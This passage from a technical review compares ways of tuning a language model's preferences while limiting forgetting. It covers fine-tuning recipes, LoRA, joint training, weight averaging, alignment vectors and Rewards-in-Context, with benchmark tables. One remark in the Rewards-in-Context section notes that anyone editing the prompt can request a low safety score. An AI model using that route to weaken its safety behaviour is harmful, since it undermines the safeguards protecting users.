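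Preference pairs don't provide on-policy data by themselves. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad replies, and it caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Q-Adapter learns from fixed pairs too. If it does cause less forgetting than DPO at the same level of success, on-policy data can't be the reason.

Researchers also disagree about the role of KL divergence in forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues report that the two were not always linked in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on science questions and likewise found that divergence did not fully predict forgetting. Models learned the task faster with supervised fine-tuning, but it disrupted more of the internal circuits behind their earlier abilities.

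A theorem in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) suggests why fine-tuning on new data alone may cause forgetting. It treats the model as a mixture of an old kind of reply, with weight β, and a new kind, with weight 1 − β. In supervised fine-tuning on new replies, reducing β always lowers the loss, which is lowest when β is zero. A real model can give new replies to new prompts and keep the old ones elsewhere, so it need not forget everything, but keeping the old replies does not lower the loss.

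### How much of the problem is the training recipe?

Estimates of forgetting vary widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered general abilities by 33.2 points on average. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than people think. It points out that some studies use one fixed recipe or pick the learning rate (the size of each training step) that gives the best result on the new task. It also cites earlier work in which smaller steps preserved more general ability with about the same gain.

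A smaller learning rate doesn't always help, though. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that a tenfold smaller rate reduced forgetting, but the model never scored as high on the new task, even with more passes through the data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one pass through a set of reasoning examples lowered Qwen3-14B's IFEval score from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at a rate five times smaller.

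LoRA also does not reliably prevent forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) tested it by teaching a Qwen model Korean. At its best learning rate, LoRA reduced forgetting by only 12.0%, and it reduced learning by 27.1%. Most of the reduction in forgetting came from freezing the output layer.

Some single-model methods do better. *PLATE* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning examples. With ordinary LoRA, the model lost about 16 points on IFEval. With PLATE, a different kind of adapter, it gained as much in maths as with LoRA, about 13 points, and lost almost nothing on IFEval. The training data differ too much for a direct comparison with Q-Adapter's 11-point loss, but the result shows that a method can avoid such a loss without a second pass through the model.

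*When to Adapt* (Hou and Wang, 2026) presents an adapter designed to have little effect on inputs unrelated to its training. The adapter stores short sequences of tokens from the training text. When one of these sequences appears again, the adapter adds a correction to the frozen model's internal state at four layers, and a learned gate shrinks corrections that don't fit. Qwen3 models customised for news classification or medical questions kept 99.4% to 100.1% of their average performance on other tasks. The adapter still activated on about a quarter of unrelated tokens, but its corrections there averaged only 0.08% of the size of the internal state.

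This works because medical text has its own vocabulary. Caution is harder because a risky request can be about Wi-Fi, chemistry or a neighbour's car, so vocabulary alone may not be enough to determine when the adapter should act.

### Training on old and new goals together

A developer with all the original data could avoid much of the problem by training on everything at once. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared this with training in sequence. The model, Llama 3 8B, learned from preference pairs through DPO and from example replies through supervised fine-tuning.

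Their first method, ALRIGHT, chooses at random before each step whether to train on the pairs or on the examples. The second, MAXRIGHT, picks the goal with the larger weighted gap between its current loss and its best achievable loss. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's replies to those in the preference dataset, for three ways of dividing the training between the two goals.

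| Share of training on preferences | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 57.19% | 65.62% | 59.38% |
| Both losses at every step | 81.88% | 84.22% | 88.42% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28% | 85.78% | 87.34% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56% | 86.09% | 83.75% |

Joint training did better by about 18 to 31 points. On MMLU, the differences were at most three points and did not always favour joint training. Computing both losses at every step took up to 58% longer than training in sequence, while the alternating methods added little time.

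Fernando and colleagues also prove that, for some datasets, DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning stays a fixed distance from the best compromise, however long each stage lasts. Alternating between the two at random does approach that compromise. This is consistent with the earlier result that several rounds of KL-regularised training add up their rewards, because the second stage in the theorem is plain supervised fine-tuning, with no penalty for moving away from the first stage's model. Fernando and colleagues argue that adding a penalty would not fully solve the problem, because it would apply to different prompts from those used in the first stage.

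If the company doesn't have the original data, it can use replay instead, preferably with prompts about maths, languages and other abilities it wants to keep. The replay baseline in the Q-Adapter experiments reused the new domain's prompts, so replay may work better than it did there.

### Averaging weights instead of outputs

Fine-tuning normally fixes the strength of a preference. Several methods keep it adjustable while running only one model. Rewarded soups, which Rame and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model per reward from the same starting point and averages their weights:

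θ(*w*) = *w*₁θ₁ + *w*₂θ₂ + …

Here θᵢ stands for all the weights of model *i*, and the coefficients *wᵢ* add up to one. If training changes the weights only slightly, each logit changes almost in proportion to the change in weights. Averaging the weights then gives nearly the same logits as averaging the models' outputs, so a soup approximates multi-objective decoding with the compute of a single model.

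Averaging two models' weights fails to approximate averaging their outputs when changes to the weights interact. Suppose a logit is the product of two weights. One model has weights 2 and 1 and another has 1 and 2, so both give a logit of 2, and the average of their outputs is also 2. Averaging their weights instead gives 1.5 and 1.5, for a logit of 2.25. A large network multiplies many such changes together.

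The direct comparisons in earlier sections have no clear winner. Mixing outputs did better in most of Shi, Chen and colleagues' three-reward tests and in Liu, Guo and colleagues' work on a single preference, but averaging weights did better in the Swiss-Knife tests.

### Alignment vectors

Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, subtract a model's original weights from its weights after preference training. They call the difference an alignment vector, and add it back at any strength λ:

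θ = θ_original + λ · (θ_trained − θ_original)

This is DeRa's formula with model weights in place of logits. The experiment used DPO to train Mistral 7B to prefer expert medical answers over generic ones, and generic ones over refusals. For each question in a set, the evaluation then measured which of three prepared replies the model gave the highest probability per token.

| λ | Expert | Generic | Declines |
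|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| −0.7 | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| −1.2 | 3% | 13% | 84% |

One vector covered the whole range, including behaviour opposite to its training. Instructing the model in the prompt to decline medical questions raised the last column only to 15%.

But the vector also changed the model's behaviour outside medicine. At λ = −1.2, the model favoured declining 77% of financial questions and 74% of legal ones. The vector evidently encoded expert behaviour in general more than anything about medicine. This made it hard to combine vectors from different domains. One test aimed for a model that declined medical and financial questions but answered legal ones like an expert. The best setting gave the wanted reply the highest probability for 46% of medical, 42% of financial and 78% of legal questions. A model trained directly for that combination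 reached 98% or more in all three domains.

Shahriar and colleagues describe their method as 12 times faster than direct training, comparing 155 hours of searching for coefficients with 1,944 hours of training a separate model for each of the 27 combinations of behaviour. The 155 hours exclude training the three vectors, which takes about 72 hours each. Including that time reduces the advantage to about five times. The search also found settings for only 22 of the 27 combinations. A company that needs one combination would get a better model from a single 72-hour training run.

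Another of their experiments is more encouraging for adding a preference to a finished model. They added the medical vector to a version of Mistral that already had safety training. As λ went from −1 to 1, the preference for expert answers rose by 81 points, while the safety measure varied by only 11.

Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, subtract a pretrained model's weights from those of the chat model built on it to isolate the effect of alignment. They then train the pretrained model on new documents and add the difference back. Halving both the change from this training and the added difference worked well across three model families. The method adds knowledge rather than a preference, and it requires the developer to have released the pretrained model. However, the result is a single model, whereas Fleshman and Van Durme note that doing the same with outputs, as in emulated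 fine-tuning, would require storing and running several.

### Asking for a reward in the prompt

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the strength of each preference in the prompt. The method scores every reply in the training data with reward models and adds the scores to the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to write replies that match the scores. Few replies in the original data score highly on every preference, so the model generates more, and training continues on the better ones.

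To use the model, a user requests a score for each reward. With two rewards, the program sets these scores from the user's weights. The reward with the larger weight gets the maximum score. For the other, the program doubles the weight and sets the score that fraction of the way up the range. For example, if a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and humour 0.3, the requested scores are the maximum for helpfulness and 60% of the way up the range for humour.

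Tests with Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and on summaries gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups or than models trained by PPO for each weighting. The separately trained PPO models in turn beat the soups on the HH-RLHF tasks. Rewards-in-Context was also much cheaper for two rewards:

| Method | Models trained | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate PPO model for each of five weightings | 5 | 1,477 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 623 |
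| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 153 |

The same reward models labelled the training data and scored the results, so the scores may overstate the improvement a reader would notice. The method's low cost also makes it look like a better fit for the company's problem than it is. The company doesn't have the original reward, so it would have to label replies with public reward models and hope that they cover what it wants to keep. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning could damage abilities without a label, such as French grammar. Anyone who can edit the full prompt can also ask for a low safety score, a risk that Yang, Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

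### What each approach needs

The number of users also affects the choice. A service that averages weights has to build a separate model for each setting, but one that mixes outputs or puts the setting in the prompt can serve users with different settings from the same models. In the table, "passes" means the number of times a network runs for each new token.

| Approach | Needed for training | In memory | Passes per token | Access to the aligned model | Strength adjustable later? |
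|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning or DPO | Example replies or pairs | One model | One | Weights | Only by mixing with the original |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | A reward and many generated replies | One model | One | Weights | Only by mixing with the original |
| Joint training or replay | New data, plus old data or the model's own replies | One model | One | Weights | Only by mixing with the original |
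| Q-Adapter | Pairs | One model, a LoRA module and two caches | Two | Weights | Not through α0, only by mixing with the original |
| Policy adapter | A reward function | Large model and a small one | One large, one small | Token probabilities | No, because training used the combined output |
| Difference of two small models | Data to tune a small model | Large model and two small ones | One large, two small | Token probabilities | Yes |
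| Token scorer | Pairs or scored replies | Large model and a scorer | One large, plus the scorer's runs | Probabilities of likely tokens | Usually, though the rule is inexact |
| DeRa | One fine-tuned copy | Two models | Two | Weights | Yes |
| Multi-objective decoding | One fine-tuned model per preference | All the models | One per model | Weights | Yes |
| Rewarded soups | One fine-tuned model per preference | One model, with the others in storage | One | Weights | Yes, by rebuilding the model |
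| Alignment vectors | One fine-tuned copy per preference | One model, with the vectors in storage | One | Weights | Yes, by rebuilding the model |
| Rewards-in-Context | Reward models to label replies | One model | One | Weights | Yes, in the prompt |
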